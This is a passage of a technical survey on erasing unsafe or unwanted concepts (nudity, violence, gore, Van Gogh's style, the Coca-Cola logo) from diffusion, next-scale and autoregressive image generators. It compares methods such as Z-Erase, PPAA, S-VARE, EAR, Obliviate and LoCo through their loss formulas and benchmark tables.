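*Z-Erase* applied earlier methods, including ESD and EraseAnything, directly to the shared attention matrices of Z-Image Turbo, the few-step version of the model. The edited models produced noise, which the paper calls generation collapse. Training fewer of the matrices did not help, and changing even a single layer ruined the image. The evidence for this is a set of example images, without quality scores.

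The team attributes the collapse to the shared weights. The algebra makes that plausible, but two of their own trials fit it poorly. The feed-forward layers also process both text and image, yet training them had almost no effect on erasure, and the team doesn't report that it caused a collapse. Training the "context refiner" did produce noise, even though it appears to be the pair of blocks that only text passes through.

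Training weights that process the image doesn't always ruin the model either. ESD-u trains such weights in Stable Diffusion, and Z-Image's developers trained the shared weights further to make an image-editing version. The loss and the learning rate probably matter too.

### Z-Erase step by step

Z-Erase adds a LoRA to the query, key and value matrices but applies it only to text tokens:

$$h_{\text{image}} \mapsto W\,h_{\text{image}}, \qquad h_{\text{text}} \mapsto (W + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{text}}$$

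The paper calls this gate the "Stream Disentangled Concept Erasure Framework". In effect, it gives text its own attention matrices again, as in a dual-stream block. The edit still affects the image tokens, because they attend to the altered text, but the weights that process them do not change.

The gate makes the edit harder to build into a released model. Merging this LoRA into the weights would apply it to the image tokens too. The alternative is to ship a second set of matrices for text, but the file would still contain the original matrices for the image tokens, and anyone could use those for the text tokens too.

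The LoRA trains on three losses. The erase loss is ESD's negative guidance on velocities, with $\eta = 2$ where EraseAnything used 1. The attention loss is EraseAnything's, including the shuffled prompts. The preservation loss compares the edited model with the original:

$$L_{\text{pr}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{pr}}) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_{\text{pr}})\|_2^2$$

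Here $c_{\text{pr}}$ is a concept to keep, such as "girl" when the target is "nude". Unlike EraseAnything's reconstruction loss, this loss avoids training on pictures that contain the target.

To balance erasure against preservation, Z-Erase treats preservation as a limit. Each training step should reduce the erasure losses as much as possible while the preservation loss rises no faster than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows. With $L_{\text{er}}$ for the sum of the erase and attention losses, the solution is to move the weights by $-\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and

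$$d = \nabla L_{\text{er}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{pr}}, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla L_{\text{er}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{pr}} - \varepsilon}{\|\nabla L_{\text{pr}}\|^2}\right)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $\nabla L_{\text{er}} = (3, -2)$, $\nabla L_{\text{pr}} = (0, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Following the erasure gradient alone would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 2. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = (3, -0.5)$. The first weight changes as much as it would without the correction, and the preservation loss rises at the permitted rate of 0.5.

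Computing both gradients separately would double the cost of training, so Z-Erase estimates $\lambda$ from the last change in the preservation loss:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \beta\left[\frac{L_{\text{pr}}(\theta_{t-1}) - L_{\text{pr}}(\theta_t)}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right]$$

This rule is simpler than it looks. When the updates are added up, all the intermediate losses cancel. Both $\lambda$ and the preservation loss start at zero, because an untrained LoRA changes nothing, and so

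$$\lambda_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,L_{\text{pr}}(\theta_t) - \beta\varepsilon t$$

With the settings for nudity ($\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$), the weight on preservation is 100 times the current preservation loss, minus an allowance that grows to 0.1 over the 1,000 training steps. Training therefore pulls the model back harder as it drifts further from the original. The team also proves that the method converges to a point where neither objective can improve without harming the other, but the proof assumes step sizes that shrink over time, while the experiments use fixed ones.

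Training takes about 35 minutes per concept on one GPU, compared with 20 for plain fine-tuning.

### Older methods behind the same gate

For the main comparison, the team also put the gate around all the older fine-tuning methods. The table shows exposed body parts and violent images detected for the 4,703 I2P prompts. FID and CLIP score were measured on 10,000 COCO captions after nudity was erased.

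| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Body parts | Violent images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 649 | 1,086 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 324 | 26.46 | 31.25 |
| MACE | 199 | 382 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| EAP | 268 | 447 | 27.32 | 30.71 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | – | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| Concept Ablation | 333 | 402 | 29.30 | 29.05 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 668 | 31.96 | 27.13 |

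With the gate, the fine-tuned models all produce usable pictures. ESD and EraseAnything had produced noise without it, so their losses can't be the whole cause of the collapse. The collapse depended on where the update acted, which is the best evidence for the team's explanation.

ESD-u removes more nudity on Z-Image (44%) than ESD did in three earlier FLUX.1 studies (13% to 18%). UCE removes the most nudity and damages ordinary pictures the most, as it did in Gao and colleagues' FLUX.1 experiment.

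The ablation, also on nudity, raises a question about how well the team tuned the older methods:

| Losses used | Body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | 206 | 29.65 | 29.86 |
| Erase and attention | 148 | 30.04 | 29.12 |
| Erase and preservation | 235 | 26.42 | 31.28 |
| Attention and preservation | 314 | 27.15 | 31.16 |
| All three | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

Z-Erase uses ESD's loss as its erase loss. Used with the gate and no other loss, it leaves 206 body parts, while the ESD-u baseline leaves 362 and has a worse FID. The difference presumably comes from settings such as $\eta$, the learning rate or the choice of layers. This difference accounts for more than three quarters of Z-Erase's lead over ESD-u, so the new losses contribute much less to that lead than it appears from the main table.

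However, adding the attention loss to the other two removes another 74 body parts and barely lowers image quality. Adding the preservation loss brings FID nearly back to that of the unedited model, and only 13 body parts return. The ablation has no run with a fixed $\lambda$, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive balancing is better than a well-chosen constant.

Z-Erase's advantage is smaller under attack. Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity in 24.9% of cases after Z-Erase and 26.7% after EraseAnything, compared with 92.6% in the unedited model. Deleting the target word's attention columns, which had already proved brittle in FLUX.1, lowered the rate only to 82.8%.

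The results for objects are hard to interpret. The paper reports "classification accuracy" on ten easy subjects, including cats, cars and pizza, as 24.7% before any edit and 23.1% after Z-Erase. These figures look more like CLIP similarity scores, since Z-Image can surely draw a recognisable cat more than a quarter of the time. A drop of 1.6 points is little evidence that the objects were erased. DiT-Localization, a 2025 method that blanks out the target's text vectors in the layers that respond to it most, lowered the figure to 17.5%.

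### Training only the layer that lets text in

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* describes PPAA, a method that leaves Z-Image's shared weights unchanged. It trains only the "Cap Embedder", the layer that projects the text encoder's output into the transformer. Image tokens never pass through this layer, so PPAA needs no gate, and a developer can replace the original layer with the edited one in the released weights.

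PPAA was designed for the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like UCE, it uses an anchor concept $c_*$, but it doesn't require the target $c$ to end up exactly on the anchor. With $\cos$ for the cosine similarity of two vectors, its main losses are

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(Wc,\, W^{\text{old}}c) - m_{\text{push}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\!\left(0,\; m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wc,\, W^{\text{old}}c_*)}{\cos(W^{\text{old}}c,\, W^{\text{old}}c_*)}\right)$$

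The push loss moves the target's output away from its old direction until the similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. A lower $m_{\text{push}}$ erases more. The pull loss makes the output keep a share $m_{\text{pull}}$ of its original similarity to the anchor, so that erasing Barack Obama doesn't also remove what he has in common with other people. Two more losses protect the anchor and the unprompted prediction.

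The pull loss uses a ratio because concepts start at very different distances from their anchors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the similarity between 50 celebrities and their generic anchor ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. At the standard setting of $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$, the loss therefore sets the minimum similarity at about 0.05 for the least similar celebrity and 0.35 for the most similar. A fixed threshold would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second, and it did worse in the paper's ablation.

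A small test on FLUX.1 covered three targets: Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. They remained recognisable in 1% of images after PPAA, 0% after ESD and 33% after UCE. ESD changed images of other concepts far more than PPAA or UCE did. Its CMMD, which measures the distance between the edited model's images and the original model's, was 1,512, compared with 240 for PPAA and 268 for UCE.

For Z-Image, the paper shows only sample pictures, in which the target disappears and other subjects still look right. It reports no erasure rate, preservation score, or comparison with another method. The samples are evidence against the claim in *Z-Erase* that its gate is "a prerequisite for stable erasure" in single-stream models. They also make the failure of the context refiner edit more puzzling, since the refiner is also a text-only part of the model. PPAA's losses stop changing the weights once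 a set margin is reached, while ESD's loss has no such limit. This may be why PPAA's edit left the model intact and ESD's destroyed its pictures.

### Beyond Z-Image Turbo

*Z-Erase* also tests HunyuanImage-3.0, Tencent's much larger 80-billion-parameter model, which it also classes as single-stream. With the same settings, Z-Erase reduced the count of body parts from 628 to 145, while EraseAnything reduced it to 231. FID rose only from 23.1 to 23.6 after Z-Erase. Confining the update to text tokens therefore works in at least two models of very different sizes from different developers.

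The claim about collapse has narrower support. The HunyuanImage-3.0 results cover only Z-Erase, EraseAnything behind the gate and DiT-Localization, not direct fine-tuning. The documented collapses are in Z-Image Turbo, a distilled model. The *Z-Image* model card specifies 50 steps with guidance for the standard version, which at two passes per step makes 100 evaluations of the network. Turbo uses 8. Because Turbo has to do more in each pass, it may be unusually easy to break, whether or not its text and image share weights.

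Applying ESD directly to the standard Z-Image would help separate the two causes. So would training only the single-stream blocks of FLUX.1 [dev], which share weights in the same way but belong to a model that takes tens of steps. If those edits also produced noise, shared weights would be the likelier cause. If they didn't, "generation collapse" might be mainly a problem of few-step models.

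## Infinity, Janus-Pro, Liquid and Emu3-Gen: images generated as a sequence of tokens

FLUX.1 and Z-Image work on the whole image at every step, whereas an autoregressive generator builds the image from tokens, predicting each from those before it, much as a language model generates text. It predicts neither noise nor velocity, so erasure methods designed for diffusion and flow-matching models need a different training target.

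### Image tokens

An image tokeniser converts a picture into tokens. Its encoder compresses each patch into a vector and looks up the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, the codebook. That entry's position in the list is the patch's token. A decoder turns a finished grid of tokens back into pixels.

Janus-Pro, Liquid and Emu3-Gen generate images by predicting one token at a time. The prompt comes first in the sequence, and the image tokens follow row by row from the top left, so these models have no cross-attention layers. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liquid represents a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. Emu3-Gen uses 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 for a 720 by 720 image. Janus-Pro uses 576 tokens for a 384 by 384 image.

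For each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every codebook entry. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities and the sampler draws one token. The probability of a whole image $x$ of $N$ tokens, given the prompt $c$, is then

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)$$

where $x_{<k}$, the prefix, stands for all image tokens before position $k$.

Next-scale generators, also called visual autoregressive models, work from coarse to fine. Infinity first predicts a single token for the entire image, then a 2 by 2 grid, and so on through about ten scales for a 512 by 512 image. It predicts all the tokens of one scale at once. Each grid $r_i$ holds only what the coarser grids left out, and the decoder receives their sum:

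$$f_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \operatorname{upsample}(\operatorname{lookup}(r_i))$$

Infinity's tokens are strings of bits. The tokeniser keeps only the sign of each number in a vector, and the model predicts each sign with a separate two-way classifier. The 2-billion-parameter version, Infinity-2B, uses 32 bits per token, which allows about 4.3 billion different tokens, far too many for a single softmax.

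*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompt influences Infinity's image in two ways. The model cross-attends to the prompt's Flan-T5 vectors, and it predicts the first scale from a start token, which is the average of those vectors.

### From noise to logits

Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods based on noise, velocities or denoising paths do not apply directly to autoregressive models. For example, one variant of Concept Ablation trains a diffusion model to produce random noise for the target prompt. When Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, applied this directly to Infinity, the model lost its ability to generate images from text. Subtracting one token from another is also meaningless, because a token's codebook number is only a label.

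Logits, however, are ordinary numbers, and ESD's negative guidance can use them in place of noise predictions. With $z$ for the original model's logits, the training target is

$$z_{\text{tgt}} = z(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\,z(c) - z(\varnothing)\,]$$

A softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities. For each possible token $v$, this gives

$$p_{\text{tgt}}(v) \;\propto\; p(v \mid \varnothing)\left[\frac{p(v \mid \varnothing)}{p(v \mid c)}\right]^{\eta}$$

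This is the distribution that ESD started from, applied to one token instead of a whole image. Suppose a codebook has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 without a prompt and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the target prompt. At $\eta = 1$, the new probabilities are 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, so the first token, which was the most likely with the prompt, becomes rare.

The harder problem is that tokens depend on each other. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, and later steps can repair some of the damage from earlier ones. A next-token generator never revises a token, and each token becomes part of the input for all that follow. Suppose an edit gives every token a 0.1% chance of a damaging error, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a Janus-Pro image is then

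$$1 - 0.999^{576} \approx 0.44$$

It is 64% for Liquid's 1,024 tokens and 98% for Emu3-Gen's 4,096. Real errors are not independent, because one bad token makes the input less like the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

Infinity takes far fewer steps, but an error at a coarse scale affects a large part of the picture. Bitwise self-correction partly prepares the model for such errors by flipping up to 30% of the bits at random during training and teaching the next scale to correct the result.

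*SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way an edit can ruin the image. Pushing the logits away from their usual values can flatten them, so every option becomes about equally likely and the sampler draws tokens almost at random. The method adds a penalty whenever the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, exceeds a set limit.

### VARE and S-VARE: sharing the coarser tokens

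Zhong and colleagues first trained an edited Infinity-2B to respond to a target prompt as the original would to a harmless version of that prompt, comparing the two models' predictions at every scale. The resulting images were incoherent, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to errors building up from one scale to the next.

Their framework, VARE, gives both models the same coarser tokens. These come from the image that the original model generates for the harmless prompt. Let $c$ be the target prompt and $c_*$ the harmless one. With the shared tokens as input, write $q_i(c)$ for the edited model's prediction at scale $i$ and $q^*_i(c)$ for the original model's. The loss is

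$$L_{\text{VARE}} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\big\|\,q_i(c) - q^*_i(c_*)\,\big\|_2^2$$

In one training pair, a woman bathes naked in a hot spring, and in the harmless version she wears a bikini. At the fifth scale, both models receive the first four grids of the bikini picture. Only the prompts differ, so the edited model only has to learn to treat "naked" like the harmless wording. When it later generates an image by itself, a harmless first scale gives it coarse tokens similar to those in training, and the next scale can continue from them. Zhong and colleagues also tried the naked picture's coarse tokens as the shared input, which reduced the collapse but still gave distorted images.

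Their full method, S-VARE, keeps the shared tokens and replaces the squared error. It rounds the original model's predictions to bits and trains the edited model to predict those bits with a cross-entropy loss, as in Infinity's own training. A filter then leaves out tokens that are already nearly right. A bit counts as wrong if the edited model gives its correct value a probability below one half, and a token enters the loss only if more than 25% of its bits are wrong, which means at least 9 out of 32. Zhong and colleagues chose this limit to match the range of errors that Infinity had learned to correct. Let $b_i$ be the rounded bits and $q_i(b_i; c)$ the probabilities that the edited model gives them. With $F_i$ as the filter and a minus sign that the printed formula lacks, the erasure loss is

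$$L_{\text{FCE}} = -\sum_i F_i \odot \log q_i(b_i; c)$$

A preservation loss keeps the edited model's predictions for the harmless prompts close to the original's. It measures the gap with the KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q^*_i(c_*)\;\|\;q_i(c_*)\big)$$

This loss uses the same 50 harmless prompts as the erasure loss, so it protects unrelated concepts only indirectly. Training takes 500 iterations on one GPU and changes the cross-attention and feed-forward layers.

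The table compares S-VARE with older methods for erasing nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style. "Harmless body parts" are those, such as feet, that the edit should leave unchanged. The FID scores are for the model with nudity erased.

| Method on Infinity-2B | Sensitive body parts | Harmless body parts | Church recognised | Other objects recognised | Van Gogh recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
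| Unedited | 158 | 112 | 94.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 31.1 |
| UCE | 122 | 100 | 92.8% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 37.8 |
| ESD-x | 26 | 6 | 3.8% | 58.1% | 16.2% | 33.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 20 | 10 | 8.2% | 66.2% | 12.8% | 34.7 |
| VARE with squared error | 32 | 34 | 9.8% | 68.9% | 18.4% | 33.7 |
| S-VARE | 5 | 57 | 4.4% | 75.7% | 8.2% | 32.8 |

Zhong and colleagues ran the older methods inside VARE because fine-tuning failed without it. With VARE's shared tokens, ESD and Concept Ablation erased all three targets fairly well but preserved other content poorly. After ESD-x erased nudity, the detector found only 6 harmless body parts, down from 112. S-VARE preserved many more but still lost about half.

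UCE's failure is more surprising, since Infinity has the separate cross-attention layers that UCE was designed for. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the T5 encoder and the transformer are robust to small changes in word vectors. The start token may be another reason, because it carries a summary of the prompt directly into the first scale and isn't changed by an edit to the cross-attention keys and values.

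In S-VARE's ablation on churches, most of the improvement came from the filtered cross-entropy, which lowered recognition of churches from 9.8% to 4.1% and raised recognition of other objects from 68.9% to 73.5%. The preservation loss raised recognition of other objects further, to 75.7%. Erasure weakened quickly when the filter's threshold was raised so that fewer tokens entered the loss. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, 7.4% of images contained nudity when a token needed more than 25% wrong bits to enter the loss, 21.7% at 50% and 40.2% at 75%.

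The unedited model produced nudity for 75.9% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 21.7% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and S-VARE lowered the MMA-Diffusion rate to 3.5%. These attacks were written for diffusion models, so prompts optimised against Infinity could be more effective. S-VARE also worked well on several objects at once. After it erased ten ImageNet classes together, the erased objects were still recognisable in 3.7% of images, compared with an average of 2.5% when it erased them separately, and FID rose by about two points.

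### EAR: training on windows of tokens

*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses concept erasure in Janus-Pro, which processes the prompt and the image with the same language model. Its first attempt adapted ESD to the 7-billion-parameter version and trained on randomly chosen image tokens. Parts of the picture became meaningless, and a model trained to erase "nudity" still generated it when the prompt contained the word "naked". The paper supports both findings with only a few sample images.

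Most tokens in a picture of a church show sky or grass, and training on those damages the model without helping to erase the church. Training on single tokens also ignores how they fit together. EAR deals with both problems by dividing the image sequence into windows. The edited model processes the target prompt and the frozen original processes an anchor prompt. Within each window $W$, the training code adds up the differences between their internal vectors $h_t$, from which the models predict the tokens:

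$$L_W = \sum_{t \in W}\big\|\,h_t(\theta, c) - h_t(\theta^*, c_*)\,\big\|_2^2$$

The weights are updated only after a complete window, which Fan and colleagues call windowed gradient accumulation. In the second step, thresholded loss masking, the training code discards a window's gradient if $L_W$ is below 0.05, on the assumption that a window with a small difference has little to do with the target. Fan and colleagues describe the comparison as a squared distance in the method section but as a cross-entropy elsewhere, so the formula may not match the code exactly.

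The best window was 24 tokens long for Van Gogh, 48 for churches and 100 for nudity, which is one row, two rows and just over four rows of Janus-Pro's 24 by 24 grid. Fan and colleagues suggest that concepts covering more of the picture need longer windows, but area can't be the full explanation, because Van Gogh's style covers the whole picture and needed the shortest window.

EAR needs example prompts for every concept, and Fan and colleagues built a benchmark called ECGVF (Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter) to supply them. Six language models write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept. Janus-Pro generates an image from each prompt, and a classifier rejects the pair if the concept is missing from the image whose prompt includes it or appears in the other image. This removes prompts that wouldn't be useful for training the model.

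Fan and colleagues used ECGVF to test the erasure of churches and Van Gogh. The unedited model drew the target concept for 100% of the test prompts, as expected if the same filter selected the prompts. EAR lowered recognition to 11% for churches and 8% for Van Gogh. FID rose from 25.37 to 29.63 for churches and 32.33 for Van Gogh.

For nudity, EAR was trained on an existing, unfiltered collection of prompts and tested on 1,539 prompts, most of which hint at nudity without naming it. It reduced the share of images with nudity from 57.7% to 24.8%, but doubled FID to 50.42. The paper gives no figures for any other erasure method.

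Some of those test prompts didn't work on Janus-Pro even before the edit. Prompts with unusual formatting or rare words, such as "pure eroguro!", often produced nearly the same picture, with blue sky above and a dark silhouette below. Fan and colleagues interpret this picture as a memorised image that the model produces when it can't parse a prompt. A low nudity rate on attack prompts from the diffusion literature can therefore result from Janus-Pro's failure to parse them rather than from the edit.

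Another drawback of testing autoregressive erasure on Janus-Pro is that the results may not apply to longer token sequences. Liquid uses about twice as many tokens per image, and Emu3-Gen about seven times as many.

### Obliviate: comparing predictions on the same image

Shakibania and colleagues tested their method, Obliviate, on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. Obliviate keeps ESD's negative guidance on logits but changes the tokens on which the original model makes its two predictions.

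If the prompted and unprompted predictions come from two separately generated images, they may be largely unrelated. At position 300, the image for "Coca-Cola logo" may be halfway through a letter, while the image for the empty prompt shows grass. The difference between the logits then reflects the difference between letters and grass as much as the brand. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid with separate images, as they say EAR does, the model's images deteriorated well before the logo disappeared.

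Obliviate generates one image $\hat x$ from the target prompt. The frozen original model then reads that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it:

$$z^{(k)}_{\text{tgt}} = z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\,z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, c) - z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

Both predictions now continue the same half-finished letter. The model tends to complete the logo when it has the prompt and to drift towards something more neutral when it doesn't. The predictions therefore differ most at the tokens that continue the logo, and differ little across most of the background.

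The method trains on all positions of an image at once. When the tokens are already known, a transformer can compute the predictions for every position in one pass, so a single Liquid image supplies 1,024 training signals. In a demonstration with the Coca-Cola logo, updates on single positions had erased nothing after 40 steps, while updates on whole images took effect within 20.

For each position, Obliviate compares whole distributions instead of drawing one token as the correct answer:

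$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(k)}_{\text{tgt}}\;\|\;p^{(k)}_\theta\big)$$

Many different tokens look almost the same once decoded, so cross-entropy on a single sampled token would penalise the model for choosing an equally good alternative. In Liquid, replacing the KL divergence with cross-entropy raised FID from 15.41 to 23.24 and left slightly more nudity in images from three of four prompt sets.

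This seems to contradict an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in which Infinity collapsed when they used KL divergence for erasure and cross-entropy for preservation. But they swapped both losses at once, so the collapse may have come from the weaker preservation loss. The targets also differ, because Infinity predicts bits and can correct flipped ones, while Liquid predicts one of 8,192 codebook entries.

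Shakibania and colleagues did not compare Obliviate with VARE, which they consider inapplicable because it targets next-scale models. But the central idea is much the same, since both methods compare predictions on identical image tokens so that differences between two pictures don't distort the training signal. VARE uses the harmless picture and teaches the model not to start drawing the target, while Obliviate uses the harmful picture and teaches the model to turn away from a target it has already started to draw.

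EAR is the only earlier autoregressive method in the nudity comparison. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity, with FID measured on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary images. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a collection of unsafe prompts checked by people.

| Model | Method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Unedited | 45.8 | 17.8 | 91.6 | 20.3 | 14.24 |
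| Liquid | Negative prompt | 17.7 | 7.7 | 35.8 | 7.6 | 16.24 |
| Liquid | Obliviate | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | Unedited | 45.9 | 7.7 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 12.14 |
| Emu3-Gen | Negative prompt | 10.3 | 3.4 | 24.2 | 3.2 | 15.80 |
| Emu3-Gen | Obliviate | 5.0 | 1.2 | 11.6 | 1.3 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | Unedited | 62.1 | 14.4 | 55.8 | 18.7 | 12.39 |
| Janus-Pro | Negative prompt | 18.5 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 13.74 |
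| Janus-Pro | EAR | 28.3 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 31.63 |
| Janus-Pro | Obliviate | 18.1 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.31 |

EAR and Obliviate erase about equally well on Janus-Pro, as measured on I2P and MMA-Diffusion, but image quality is much worse with EAR. EAR's FID is two and a half times the unedited model's, while Obliviate's is unchanged. EAR's FID also doubled in Fan and colleagues' own test. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, a simple negative prompt works about as well as Obliviate.

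Shakibania and colleagues also ported Safe Latent Diffusion, which corrects each prediction during generation. The original version skips the first steps to preserve the composition. They removed this rule because a next-token generator produces the top of the image in its first steps, and skipping them would leave that area uncorrected. The port was unreliable, and on Janus-Pro it raised the nudity rate on I2P from 14.4% to 20.3%.

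Obliviate is most effective against the Coca-Cola logo. The brand's detection rate, measured by a vote of three vision-language models on each picture, fell from 94.6% to 5.2% in Liquid, from 98.7% to 4.1% in Emu3-Gen and from 87.8% to 0.2% in Janus-Pro. With EAR, the rate in Janus-Pro was still 85.6%. Shakibania and colleagues trained that EAR model themselves, and better settings might have improved the result, since EAR's best window length varies so much between concepts.

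Gore was much harder to erase. Detection fell from 87.7% to 39.1% in Liquid, from 86.9% to 56.8% in Emu3-Gen and from 94.7% to 77.8% in Janus-Pro.

The wording of the target prompt also matters. Erasing "nudity" from Emu3-Gen left an average detection rate of 27.8%, while a longer prompt that also listed pornography, sexual content and exposed genitals left 4.8%. The shorter prompt worked better for the logo, where "Coca-Cola logo" left 4.1% and a detailed description of white lettering on a red background left 91.2%. A broad concept seems to need a broad description, while a brand is easiest to erase by name.

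Erasing several objects together is still difficult. Shakibania and colleagues merged separately trained LoRAs for ImageNet classes in Janus-Pro. With one or two classes erased, the detector found none of the erased objects. With three, four and five classes erased, it found them in 12%, 25% and 48% of images.

### Where to aim an edit in a next-scale model

S-VARE trains every scale, and EAR and Obliviate train the whole sequence. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a next-scale model where a concept enters the image, so that an edit can leave the rest unchanged.

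Their method, LoCo, measures how much a concept's words contribute through cross-attention. For layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and image position $p$, it adds up the value vectors $v_j$ of the concept's tokens, weighted by the attention $a_{p,j}$ that the position pays to each. It does this in every attention head, joins the results and takes the length of the combined vector:

$$\text{score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\|\,\Big[\sum_{j \in \text{concept}} a^{\,\ell,s,1}_{p,j}\, v^{\,\ell,s,1}_j\,;\;\dots\;;\;\sum_{j \in \text{concept}} a^{\,\ell,s,H}_{p,j}\, v^{\,\ell,s,H}_j\Big]\right\|_2$$

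Averaging over many prompts that place "The Batman" in different scenes removes the influence of any one scene. LoCo then ranks all combinations of layer, scale and position, and selects the top 5%.

Jiang and colleagues use this selection in two ways. The first needs no training. During generation, the selected positions read a harmless prompt, such as "a person walking in a snowy forest", while all others read the user's prompt. The second trains a LoRA with VARE's shared tokens but lets only the selected positions contribute to the gradient. On Infinity-8B, they counted detected body parts for the 4,703 I2P prompts:

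| Method on Infinity-8B | Body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| EAR | 163 | 94.99 | 25.72 |
| ESD with shared tokens | 144 | 32.14 | 29.85 |
| EraseAnything with shared tokens | 118 | 30.85 | 30.45 |
| S-VARE | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| LoCo, with training | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| LoCo, without training | 55 | 52.42 | 28.03 |

When LoCo trains the model, it only slightly outperforms S-VARE, but training takes 6 minutes instead of 35 and uses 40 GB of memory instead of 65. Without training, LoCo removes more nudity but seriously damages ordinary pictures. EAR's poor result is weak evidence of how well it works in Janus-Pro, because Fan and colleagues designed its windows for a sequence of tokens in rows.

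Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signal LoCo intercepts lies in the first two scales. Those scales contain only five tokens, so most of the selected positions must be at finer scales, where they contribute little of the signal. The concept would then be largely settled before the picture has any detail.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that the first scale fixes every concept in the prompt, and SACE trains only at that scale. A strong influence there is plausible because the start token summarises the whole prompt. But every later scale also receives the prompt through cross-attention, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that the first scale fixes every concept. An ablation by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that choosing which scales to train is not enough. When they selected the positions to train by scale alone, 159 of the 211 body parts remained and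 FID rose to 48.24. When they selected by layer alone, 96 body parts remained.

Wang and colleagues avoid the first two scales altogether. Changing them alters the composition of the whole picture, and a single coarse token can contain both the unsafe content and its background. Their method, ScaleErasure, leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the logits from the third scale up to somewhere between the sixth and the eighth. It replaces the usual guidance with

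$$\ell^{\text{SG}} = \ell(\varnothing) + \beta\,[\,\ell(c_*) - \ell(c)\,]$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits and $\beta$ for the guidance scale. This moves the prediction from the target towards the anchor. ScaleErasure applies it only to tokens whose cross-attention matches the target better than a list of unrelated concepts, and within those tokens only to bits that the user's prompt and the target prompt predict similarly. Stopping at a middle scale keeps the extra cost low, at 2.54 seconds per image instead of 2.33. Correcting every scale would take 3.15.

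The disagreement about the first two scales may come from the difference between training a model and correcting its logits. Training can teach a model to begin a different but coherent picture, whereas a correction to the logits has to change the picture the model is already set to produce. A crude change to the first few tokens then affects everything after them. LoCo's results fit this explanation, since its untrained version does far more damage than its trained one.

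LoCo also reduced the count of body parts from 652 to 112 in HunyuanImage-3.0, which Jiang and colleagues classify as a next-scale model. *Z-Erase* classifies the same model as a single-stream diffusion transformer, so this result may not be evidence about next-scale generation.

Next-token generators have no coarse scales for erasure to target. Each position in the sequence corresponds to a place in the picture, and the concept being erased can appear anywhere. The choice of layers still matters. Fan and colleagues trained five layers of Janus-Pro because training four erased too little and training eight or ten damaged other concepts. Obliviate instead puts a LoRA on almost every layer of the language model and uses the logit difference to pick out the relevant tokens.

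## Unified models: erasing a concept from drawing but not from recognition

EAR and Obliviate erase concepts from Janus-Pro by training its language model. Janus-Pro is a unified model, meaning it both interprets and generates images, and it uses the same language model to answer questions about pictures that a user uploads. An edit that stops it drawing a concept might therefore also stop it recognising the concept. If it can still recognise the concept, the remaining knowledge might allow it to draw the concept again.

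### What the two tasks share

Models such as Chameleon and Liquid share the most between drawing and recognition, representing words and pictures as tokens in one vocabulary. According to Shakibania and colleagues, Liquid's developers added image tokens to the 256,000-token vocabulary of the existing language model Gemma-7B and trained the model on both tasks together. The first-stage Emu3 model is also fully unified, but the erasure experiments used Emu3-Gen, a version fine-tuned for drawing.

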